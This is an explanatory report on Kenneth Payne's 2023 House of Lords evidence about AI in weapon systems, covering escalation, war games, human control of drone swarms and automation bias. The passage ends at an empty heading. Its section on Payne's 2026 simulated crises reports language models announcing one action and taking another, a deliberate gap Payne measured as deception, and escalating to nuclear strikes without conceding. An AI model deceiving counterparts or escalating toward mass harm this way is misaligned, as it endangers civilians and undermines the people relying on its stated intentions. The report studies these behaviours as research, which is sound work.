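# Kenneth Payne's 2023 evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems

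## Who was Kenneth Payne speaking to, and what was he asked?

On 20 April 2023 Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, gave oral evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapon systems to a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. He was one of four witnesses, and the official transcript, the House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), shows him answering on most of the subjects the peers raised. He said that deterring an enemy or keeping a conflict from growing depends on psychology as well as weapons, and that nobody understands well how machines handle the psychology. He thought technology had been reducing human control over weapons. He was willing to call the competition in military AI an arms race, and he doubted that arms control could contain it, though he admitted he would have liked to argue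 the opposite. He wanted the UK to set up a democratically selected public commission to debate the whole matter.

### The committee

The Lords appointed the AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 31 January 2023 as a special inquiry committee, a temporary committee set up to study one subject. The idea came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones. The motion, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 31st January 2023* (2023), named thirteen members and set a deadline of 30 November for their report.

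The chair was Lord Lisvane, a crossbencher (a peer without a party). Drone Wars UK's *Lords Committee on AI in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that he was a former Clerk of the House of Commons, that chamber's most senior official. Several other members had held defence posts. Lord Browne of Ladyton had been a Labour defence secretary and by 2023 was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. Lord Houghton of Richmond had been Chief of the Defence Staff, the professional head of the armed forces. Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative, had been a minister responsible for part of the defence equipment budget.

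Some members also declared commercial interests in the field. At the first public session, on 23 March, Houghton listed six defence and security businesses that he chaired or advised and that use AI in their products (House of Lords, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems*, 2023). Lord Sarfraz, who replaced Viscount Camrose on 27 March (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Debate*, 2023), was a venture capital investor and sat on the advisory board of the software company C3.ai.

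A Lords select committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot change the law or instruct the Ministry of Defence (MoD). The motion let this one send for people, papers and records, hire specialist advisers and meet outside Westminster. Ministers must reply to such a committee in writing, normally within two months, but they can reject any recommendation. The eventual report contained 36 conclusions and recommendations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. When the Lords debated the report the next spring, Lisvane was still pressing ministers over proposals they had declined, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Friday 19th April 2024* (2024).

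It is easy to give oral evidence too much weight, since it isn't peer reviewed and the committee is free to ignore it. Witnesses come by invitation and usually take no oath. Parliamentary privilege stops anyone suing them for what they say, though a witness who deliberately misleads a committee risks being in contempt of Parliament. According to Drone Wars UK, Payne was one of 35 people who gave evidence in person, and the peers also had nearly 70 written submissions.

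The transcript also needs careful reading. It is headed "Corrected oral evidence" but carries a notice that neither members nor witnesses have had the opportunity to correct it. The notice may be left over from an earlier version, but the transcript still contains errors. For example, it has Payne describing a "free autonomous drone" killing somebody in Libya, when he almost certainly said "fully".

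### Payne before April 2023

Payne had written two books on AI and war before he gave evidence to the committee. *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) treats strategy as a product of evolved human psychology. Early humans lived in small groups that competed and sometimes fought, so they benefited from working out what allies and enemies believed and intended. Payne argues that this social intelligence still underlies strategy. In his view, even nuclear weapons did not change this, but AI might, because for the first time something other than a human mind would be making some of the decisions.

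*I, Warbot* (2021) applies the argument to the battlefield. Payne expects machines to excel first at tactics, where problems have clear limits and success depends on speed and accuracy. He expects them to do much worse at strategy, which requires judgement about other people's minds and about what a war is for. He offers three rules for machines that fight, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Under one, a "warbot" should understand its user's intentions and work creatively to achieve them.

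Payne applied this framework fairly directly in his evidence of April 2023. He sees mind-reading as central to strategy, so in his first answer he discussed whether a machine can do any of it.

He had appeared before a different Lords committee, on international relations and defence, on 20 July 2022. The House of Lords' *Defence concepts and capabilities* (2022) lists him as deputy head and director of research in defence studies at King's at the time. Most of that session concerned money and procurement. Payne called the government's reliance on new technology a bet, though one it had to take, and said the MoD's AI strategy had a lot of aspiration but not much detail. As an example, he cited a job advertisement for someone to lead on ethics in the ministry's new Defence AI Centre, which he thought was perhaps the key post there. The salary was £40,000, in an industry that pays far more.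 He also warned the peers against projecting British fears on to potential adversaries, a point he made again about China in 2023.

### The session of 20 April

This session, the inquiry's third in public, covers questions 24 to 42, as the committee numbered its questions continuously through the inquiry. Twelve of the thirteen members attended. Lisvane opened by asking the witnesses to keep the political, military and ethical strands apart if they could, and told them that "shorter is always better". That format shaped Payne's answers, in which he cited research from memory without giving titles or authors. He referred, for example, to "a RAND USA study of a war-game" and a paper "from Stanford a few weeks ago".

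The other three witnesses came from outside the universities:

- Keith Dear was a managing director at the technology company Fujitsu. He had spent 18 years as an intelligence officer and had advised the prime minister on science and technology, and he stressed that he was speaking in a personal capacity.
- James Black was assistant director of the defence and security group at RAND Europe, the European arm of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation.
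- Courtney Bowman was global director of privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armed forces, among other customers.

The witnesses held different views. Dear was the most comfortable with delegating decisions to machines. He proposed testing humans and machines on the same scenarios, and argued that if the machines made fewer errors, it would be unethical not to give them the authority. He thought existing law already covered this. Black agreed that the legal structures were in place, but thought civilian governance of AI needed an entirely new model of regulation that could be updated much faster. Bowman repeatedly urged putting systems in the field early, training operators well, and not assuming that language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) would perform in combat as they do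 in a laboratory. Payne, the only academic on the panel, was openly less comfortable than Dear with the idea that a machine could meet the law's demands by passing a benchmark.

The House of Lords' advance notice, *AI in weapon systems* (2023), listed three possible questions. One was how AI weapons would affect warfare, including the speed of escalation, the number and nature of casualties, and use by non-state groups. Another was about safeguards against interference and malfunction, and the third was about the role of private companies. The peers covered most of these topics and went well beyond them, but nobody asked directly about casualties.

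Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked about the recent open letter that called for a six-month pause in AI development. Hamilton asked whether regulation was at all relevant when the technology moved so fast. Houghton asked what "meaningful human control" would mean in real operations, and he challenged the assumption that human involvement is always good and machine involvement bad. Later questions covered the UK's international standing and the arms race. At the end, Fairfax asked each witness for a single recommendation to the government. Payne gave two. One was the public commission. The other, which he called "very narrow", was that the UK should think about a second means of delivering nuclear weapons, since all of its own are on submarines.

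### The earlier appearance

Welcoming the panel that morning, Lisvane said Payne was there "for the second time". He cannot have been counting the July 2022 session, because none of the peers at that session sat on the AI committee, and the session's transcript does not contain the points Payne says he made "last time".

Payne did not give evidence at either of the inquiry's two earlier public sessions. On 23 March the committee heard two academic lawyers and a legal adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The House of Lords' *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023) for 30 March lists witnesses from Chatham House, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the United Nations. The UK Parliament's index entry for him, *Dr Kenneth Payne*, lists two oral evidence transcripts, which match July 2022 and April 2023.

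That leaves a private meeting, and the committee held several. The House of Lords' *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2023) lists a private discussion on 9 March, and similar notices list meetings on 9 February, 23 February and 2 March. None of them includes a guest's name. But the trade publication Airforce Technology reported that MoD officials were due to give evidence in the week of 9 March, two weeks before the first public session, so the committee was probably taking briefings in private. The founding motion allowed this, since it let members choose whether to publish evidence. Payne most likely briefed them in the same way, and there seems to be no public record of it.

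His own asides in April give a partial idea of what he told them:

- A war game run by RAND in the United States, with humans and machines working together on both sides, had escalated quickly.
- Debates about military AI stick too closely to the technology of the day and fail to look even six months or a year ahead.
- He was "a slight arms control sceptic" where AI is concerned.
- The arms race need not be a contest between China and America, or China and the West, because other states and groups will want these weapons too.

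He also said he had recommended a public commission "several times before", which may refer to the private meeting or to other occasions. So a fair part of the April evidence repeats what the committee had already heard. His remarks on GPT-4, the OpenAI language model released that March, seem new, since he didn't mention having made them before.

It is less clear whether Payne also wrote to the committee. Bowman's employer, Palantir, did so in its *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). Parliament's index entry for Payne lists no written submission, but it covers only oral transcripts, so it would not list one even if he had made it.

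### The terms the witnesses used

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The UK had no official operational definition in 2023, and the committee used similar wording in its call for evidence. Georgia Hinds, the ICRC's legal adviser, explained on 23 March that such weapons differ from others because the person who activates one does not choose the specific target, or the exact time and place of the attack. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. This does not require AI, and Hinds counted a landmine as a very rudimentary AWS.

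Phalanx, which came up repeatedly, is a better example. It is a radar-guided gun that has protected warships from incoming missiles since the 1980s. Hamilton told the Lords in the 2024 debate that a crew can operate it manually or let it find targets and open fire by itself. Payne placed it at the end of the spectrum where people cannot control each shot because missiles arrive too fast. By the ICRC's definition, autonomous weapons were therefore in service decades before the committee met. Hamilton recalled that when the peers asked about Phalanx, witnesses from the campaign Stop Killer Robots said their case did not apply to it. Governments have also been inconsistent. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the committee that Britain and the United States had at times described the same systems in opposite ways, with one saying it used them under human supervision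 and the other saying it had none and never would.

The same gun can operate with a human *in* the loop, where a sailor has to approve each engagement, or *on* the loop, where Phalanx fires on its own while a sailor watches and can stop it. The sailor on the loop may not be able to do much when the whole engagement lasts seconds. This is one reason people use the vaguer standard of meaningful human control, which requires people to understand and influence the use of force enough to be responsible for it.

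International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war. It requires armed forces, among other things, to distinguish combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Dear gave the example of an enemy putting anti-aircraft weapons on hospital roofs. Hospitals are normally off the target list, but the weapons make the decision harder for a commander, or for any machine doing the commander's job.

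Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. Britain keeps a nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times for this purpose. Deterrence can also work by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail. Dear's example was the barriers that keep cars off the pavements of Whitehall.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a patrol boat fires a warning shot, the other side sinks the boat, and by evening aircraft are bombing ports. Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had told the committee on 30 March that AI could make such escalation more likely, partly because it can be hard to tell who was behind an action.

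A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too. Suppose a country buys air-defence missiles only to shield its cities. Its neighbour sees that its own missiles are now less of a deterrent and builds more, which gives the first country a reason to buy again. Payne cited the security dilemma twice on 20 April. He thought it would push governments to accept lower standards for military AI than the public demands of driverless cars or surgical robots, and he said it was why there would be no pause in AI development.

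## How did Payne think AI would change escalation, and was he right?

Payne thought AI would make escalation harder to predict and, in one respect, more likely. Later experiments support part of what he said about machines. Language models do reason about what an opponent believes, and some treat nuclear weapons very differently from how human leaders have since 1945. His most alarming claim was that uncertainty about an enemy's automation pushes each side to strike first. There is much less evidence for this, and the war game he cited doesn't seem to have shown it.

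### The exchange on escalation

Lisvane asked how AI would affect the speed of escalation. After hearing from Dear and Black, he suggested that good intelligence about an adversary's AI might hold escalation back. Payne agreed that it could, then gave the opposite case. According to the House of Lords transcript, he said that in the RAND war game neither side knew how much the other had handed to automatic decision-makers, so "you had to jump the gun and get your retaliation in first".

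He didn't spell out the reasoning, but it is easy to fill in. Suppose two fleets face each other in a crisis. You may have several minutes to identify a suspicious radar contact if the enemy's missiles need an admiral's approval, but only seconds if software can fire them. You don't know which is true, and you could lose your fleet by wrongly assuming that an admiral must approve, so you plan for the software. The enemy can guess this, which gives it a reason to fire first. The strategist Thomas Schelling described the same problem in the nuclear age as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Automation gives each side something new to be unsure about, since satellite photographs can't show whether the other side's weapons need human approval to fire.

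Anyone making a threat has to guess how the other side will take it. Payne's broader argument was that we understood much better how people make this guess than how machines do.

Dear expected the risk to stay about the same. He compared it with finance, where computers trade in about four thousandths of a second and their errors can set off a "flash crash", a collapse in prices within minutes. Markets now use "speed bumps", short delays that machines also oversee. Dear thought armed forces would similarly end up using AI systems to guard other AI systems.

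When Lisvane asked where the speed bumps would go, Dear's answer undermined much of the trading analogy. A delay of one millisecond is said to cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year in lost advantage. A regulator can impose that delay on every trader, but no one has that power over both sides in a war. Each state would have to decide how far to slow its own weapons without knowing what its enemy had done, which is very close to Payne's problem. Dear called this a "profoundly difficult decision" and did not propose a solution.

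Black thought AI could also reduce the danger. It might help a government understand an adversary's strategic culture and see how its own moves would look to that adversary, and so provoke fewer crises by accident. But he added that analysts would also have to understand how the adversary's AI shaped its decisions, and that such questions quickly become recursive. He said most of the theory dates from the Cold War and assumes two blocs run by people. He and Payne hardly disagree here.

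### The RAND war game

Payne was probably thinking of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. It deals with conventional conflict and includes a war game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and its allies all field large numbers of autonomous systems.

The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan published a move-by-move account in December 2020. The American side opened with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision-support system, but this had little effect. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. Next, China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, as its AI directed. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed.

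China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned cargo ship and shot down unmanned anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then fired missiles at both fleets. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

This supports Payne's broader point fairly well. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. But neither RAND's summary nor the Japanese account describes anyone striking first because they couldn't tell how much the other side had automated. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation attributes the escalation to the confusing AI-directed blockade and the players' greater readiness to attack uncrewed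 machines. The switch to autonomous missile defence came closest to Payne's scenario, but the Chinese side held back. According to RAND, players chose different autonomous settings partly to signal resolve, which works only if the other side knows about them.

Payne may have had another game in mind, or he may have been drawing his own lesson from this one. The logic of pre-emption still holds up, but this game is poor evidence for it. Even a game that matched his description would show only that one group of players could reach that outcome. Another group might have ignored a lone destroyer. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games.

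In the game, escalation was least likely where people made the decisions and machines were exposed to attack, which was roughly how Japan and the United States operated. But China did the reverse and set the pace, while its opponents mostly reacted, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep people in charge.

### The theory-of-mind paper

Payne told the committee that a year earlier he would have said machines simply calculate the odds very differently from people. His example would have been AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with moves that no strong human player would have made. AlphaGo didn't need any idea of what Lee believed, because both players in Go can see the whole board and the program only had to find positions from which it was likely to win.

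The paper "from Stanford" that gave him pause was almost certainly Michal Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. Kosinski released it in February 2023 and added results for GPT-4 in March. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent believes or intends, even when those beliefs are false. Kosinski tested it with 40 short stories like those psychologists use with children. In one type, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what a person who has read only the label thinks is inside. In another, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model has to say where the owner will look for it.

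GPT-4 solved 95% of Kosinski's tests, so Payne could fairly say that it "sailed through". But Payne's comparison with a ten-year-old was generous. The February version of Kosinski's paper rated an older model, GPT-3.5, level with nine-year-olds, and the March version lowered that to seven. Most children pass such tests well before ten, so a near-perfect score can't show that a model understands people as well as a ten-year-old does.

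The main criticism had already appeared when Payne spoke. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, made trivial changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered that the person would believe the label. This suggested that the model had learned the puzzle's usual pattern. The version Kosinski published in 2024 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* used a harder test. Each story came with close variants in which nobody held a false belief, and a model had to get every variant right. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of a six-year-old.

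The figure the committee heard later fell, though not to zero. Payne was cautious about it, saying that "at least on the surface" of this one paper, machines think differently from us but with some overlap in how they judge what others think. That was enough to unsettle the view he had taken from AlphaGo. If deterrence depends on judging what others think, a machine that can recognise another's false belief might also exploit it.

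### Payne's simulated crises

Payne told the peers that studying how algorithms relate to other agents was "absolutely vital", and he later did some of this work himself. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

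On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a signal, stating what it intended to do, and an action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's choices only afterwards. Payne could therefore measure deception by comparing a model's signals with its actions.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions adapted from one by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. They saw a verbal description of each action but not its score. Complete surrender scored −95, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that raised the action by one to three rungs, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

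Payne uses the best-known result, a figure of 95%, for two different things. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which starts with announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and in another it is the share in which tactical nuclear weapons were used. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the first meaning, while *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) uses the second and calls nuclear use "near-universal".

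Both may be right, since 95% is 20 out of 21 games in each case. But the second count covers any action scoring 450 or more, and two of the rungs above that, at 850 and 950, are threats against cities and preparations to strike them, so a game could count without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. Both figures are shares of games, so neither means that the models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

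All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times accidents escalated lesser nuclear moves by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground. Opponents seldom backed off after nuclear threats and strikes, de-escalating after 25% of nuclear-level actions and 18% of those at 450 or above.

The models behaved very differently from one another, as Payne found:

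| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Actions matching signals | Reached 450 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | 79% |

(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

Claude usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low, but escalated further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned to exploit this. In every game with a deadline, it used nuclear options as the deadline approached. Gemini was erratic throughout.

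This bears directly on Payne's 2023 evidence. The models wrote at length about what their opponents believed, and their forecasts were often good. They also made mistakes that a historian of human crises would recognise. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but predicted only another threat and lost to a nuclear strike that same turn. GPT-5.2 blamed poor self-control for Claude's habit of going further than it had signalled, when this was a winning strategy. It is harder to know whether the models' written reasoning drove their choices. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 described its worsening position accurately but did little about it.

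### Where the escalation comes from

Some of these results surely come from the game's design. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won outright. A threat against cities counted in full only once either side had crossed the 450 mark. The prompts also encouraged escalation. According to one, the side striking first "will likely survive and dominate". In another, defeat meant prison or execution for the leadership. Under those conditions, it isn't very surprising that no model made a concession.

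League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own war game with AI players and at first couldn't reproduce the result. Two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute set their own agendas and found ways out of the crisis, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

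League and Dawson suggest that the objective may matter more than the model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie's rival explanation is that models learn from a literature with much about coercion and deterrence but little about de-escalation. League and Dawson admit that a few runs of each version can't settle this. Their players also wrote moves freely instead of choosing from a menu, which could explain the difference.

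The objective can't be the whole explanation, because the models Payne tested behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about holding an alliance together, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. GPT-5.2, playing itself in the same scenario, never went beyond the mildest nuclear signal in 40 turns.

In a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice instead of having them compete. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put every version of each to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending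 on the model.

The gap between 2% and 95% is smaller than it looks, because the first is a share of answers and the second is a share of games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include nuclear use. At about 9% per choice, 95% of games would. Real choices aren't independent, since one strike tends to lead to another, but even a model that rarely recommends nuclear use could still do so at some point in a long crisis.

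The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. The benchmark had no human answers for comparison, but Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

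The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching guaranteed victory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese when its side was already winning comfortably. When the score was level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

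In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often included civilian deaths and moral duty, which were not in the prompt. A Claude model had translated the prompts for the main comparison, which could have affected those results, but this test didn't use translated prompts.

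Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and it is hard to find a consistent pattern in its use of nuclear weapons. It reached 450 in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. In the benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. In Touchent's game, it launched in 93–100% of runs when it was on the final move and had orders to win. This variation fits what League and Dawson suspected and supports Payne's 2023 remark that we don't understand how machines approach these decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the exact rates are already mostly of historical interest.

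### What the experiments leave untested

None of these studies tests Payne's argument about pre-emption. His 2026 simulation did include a scenario about striking first, but both players knew from the prompt that an enemy attack was coming. His 2023 argument was about commanders who don't know how much of the enemy's decision-making is automatic. The briefings in his games removed that uncertainty by describing the opponent as a human leader with a biography and a temperament. Dear's speed bumps are also untested, because there was no second system to block a dangerous move.

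AI could also affect escalation by influencing the people who use it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so AI is more likely to cause trouble through its advice to leaders. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that existing systems could worsen people's blind spots, speed up a spiral of escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. A game between two language models can't show these effects. Testing them, or Payne's point about striking first, would require human commanders with AI advisers on both sides, and enough games to vary what each side knows about the other's automation.

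## What did Payne say about human control, the arms race and regulation?

Payne expected people to lose direct control over many uses of military AI, and he doubted that treaties could prevent it. He was probably right about fast, large-scale weapons such as drone swarms, though he got the history of "meaningful human control" wrong. His case against arms control is weaker than it sounded, because it rests mostly on one good argument, that states will cheat if the weapons are valuable enough. Britain has since moved some way towards his recommendation on nuclear weapons, but doesn't seem to have acted on his other one.

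### Mission command

When Houghton asked what human control would mean in real operations, Payne started by describing how British forces already delegate. Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, then leave them to work out how. The Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) describes mission command as a form of decentralised decision-making that still responds to direction from above.

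Suppose a captain has orders to seize a bridge so that a brigade can cross a river at dawn. She finds the bridge destroyed and takes a ford two miles upstream instead. Nobody mentioned the ford, but she knows the brigade needs to cross. A machine with the same orders might fail to account for that purpose and guard the destroyed bridge.

Commanders can rely on a captain because they can roughly predict how she will think. She is human, and the armed forces have spent years teaching her their culture. Payne told the committee that this "does not really work as well" with machines (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 20 April 2023).

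Trust had little to do with it, in Dear's view. He thought armed forces could treat machines much as they treat people, by training them, setting limits, checking that they stay within those limits and removing any that don't. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, take a middle position. They judge that machines can meet some principles of mission command, such as accepting risk, and can partly meet others, such as following a commander's intent. Machines can't meet the principle of mutual trust, because a commander can have confidence in a machine but the machine can't return it. They still want to extend mission command to machines, with each one acting freely within a human commander's intent.

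That depends on the machine understanding the intent, which was Payne's worry. He didn't think it was impossible, since one of his rules in *I, Warbot* is that machines should do this. The UK Ministry of Defence has been more cautious. In *Developing Command and Control* (2025), it keeps mission command for tactical commanders, and wants AI to help people make sense of information while people supply the judgement.

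### The "last trench-line"

Payne described meaningful human control as the "last trench-line" in a long retreat. He said people had first argued for keeping humans in the loop, then on the loop, and that advances in technology had forced them to give up each position.

Payne said the phrase "meaningful human control" had entered the debate only in the previous year and a half or so. But *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, used it ten years before he spoke. The group used it strictly, to mean that a person should know enough about the target and its surroundings, take a positive action to start each attack, and answer for the result. This is close to having a human in the loop. The phrase began as a demand for more than ministers had promised, so it wasn't a fallback position.

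The term "meaningful human control" did get vaguer later. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people were dropping Article 36's words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over each attack or over the weapon in general. In 2022 the UK adopted its own wording, "context-appropriate human involvement", as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records, and Payne may have been thinking of that. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues, though Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, found the older phrase still in use in early 2026.

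So the language has weakened, but technology can't be the whole reason. Phalanx, Payne's example of a weapon too fast for human control, had been in service for decades before the phrase existed.

Payne thought human control was easy in extreme cases such as a nuclear launch, because so much depends on the decision and an intercontinental missile takes "20 minutes or so" to arrive. The flight is usually nearer 30 minutes, but detecting and confirming the attack uses up some of that, and a missile from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. Britain has more time than most, since its submarines are meant to survive an attack and fire afterwards.

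At the other extreme is a ship under missile attack, where nobody can approve each shot. People still decide when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at. A minister made this point about automatic defences in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Lawrence Freedman, emeritus professor of war studies at King's, took a similar view in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 11 May, three weeks after Payne's session. He accepted automated defence where there is no time for anything else, but wanted people to decide what to attack and why.

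### Controlling a swarm

A drone swarm falls in what Payne called the "huge swathe of territory" between these cases. Suppose a commander sends 1,000 armed drones against an armoured brigade, and within ten minutes they find 300 possible targets. One person spending ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to approve them all. Five people could just about keep up, but they wouldn't learn much about a target in ten seconds, and jamming might cut them off from the drones. Giving a supervisor a stop button would not help much, because nobody can watch 1,000 cameras. People therefore have to make the important decisions before launch: where the drones may fly, for how long, and what they may attack.

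Whether this is meaningful control depends a lot on where the vehicles are. Article 36 accepted that one attack could include several targets, but said control stops being meaningful when a weapon makes many attacks that each need separate thought. In empty desert, the 300 vehicles could reasonably count as one attack. If the brigade drives into a town, some will be parked beside blocks of flats, and the commander's approval from an hour earlier no longer covers the situation.

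Payne was right that nobody could control every decision by every drone in a swarm. But a commander could keep the swarm out of a town, so humans could have more control than his trench example suggests.

Clement-Jones asked whether there could be a "ready reckoner" for when human control is appropriate. Payne was sceptical, because people who set limits in the calm of Westminster may change their minds when they are losing a war. This worries me more than the technical problem, since a rule that keeps drones out of towns may be only a software setting.

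### Dear's case for delegating

Dear proposed testing people and machines on the same scenarios and counting both false positives, such as firing on a civilian lorry, and false negatives, such as missing a real missile launcher. If the machine made fewer of both errors, he wanted it to have the authority to decide. He imagined a grieving parent suing the MoD for leaving the decision to a person.

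The downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is good evidence for this. The American warship USS Vincennes shot it down, killing 290 people. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

Payne replied that machines will do jobs with no human equivalent, such as flying a 10,000-strong swarm, so there may be no human error rate to compare them with. He also replied that international humanitarian law combines absolute duties, such as never deliberately attacking civilians, with the weighing of civilian deaths against military gain. He thought we often fudge the tension between the two, and saw no straightforward way to "capture a British ethics of warfare" and upload it to a machine.

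This limits Dear's test more than he acknowledged. There is a right answer to whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus, so an examiner can count mistakes. But suppose a strike on a headquarters would probably kill four civilians. The law doesn't set how many civilian deaths a headquarters can justify, and two conscientious officers could disagree. An examiner would first have to choose whose judgement counts as correct, which is the ethical question the test was meant to avoid.

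Average error rates can also hide how mistakes are distributed. A thousand drones running the same software may all make the same mistake at the same time, whereas soldiers usually make different ones. I think Dear's approach works well for recognising targets in uncluttered places, but much less well for deciding whether an attack is worth the harm.

### Automation bias and justice

Even when a person has the final say, they may simply accept what the machine recommends. Payne thought training was an important way to reduce this automation bias.

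Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from their wings and tails. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they were told was an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They also paid more attention to whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias.

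This fits Payne's view, but it doesn't show that training was the reason. The cadets got 77% right in the practice round and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who know the answer have less reason to take advice. The civilians also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and nobody was in danger.

Payne then asked what happens to justice if a machine commits a war crime. He could imagine punishing a company or government for building or using the machine, but not restorative justice, in which an offender faces the people harmed and tries to repair the damage. A drone can't sincerely apologise to them. Hepworth and colleagues would answer that a chain of people always decides to deploy the weapon, and those people could meet survivors or pay compensation. But if everyone in the chain acted reasonably and the software failed anyway, survivors may find nobody who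 feels responsible, which seems to be what troubled Payne.

### The pause letter

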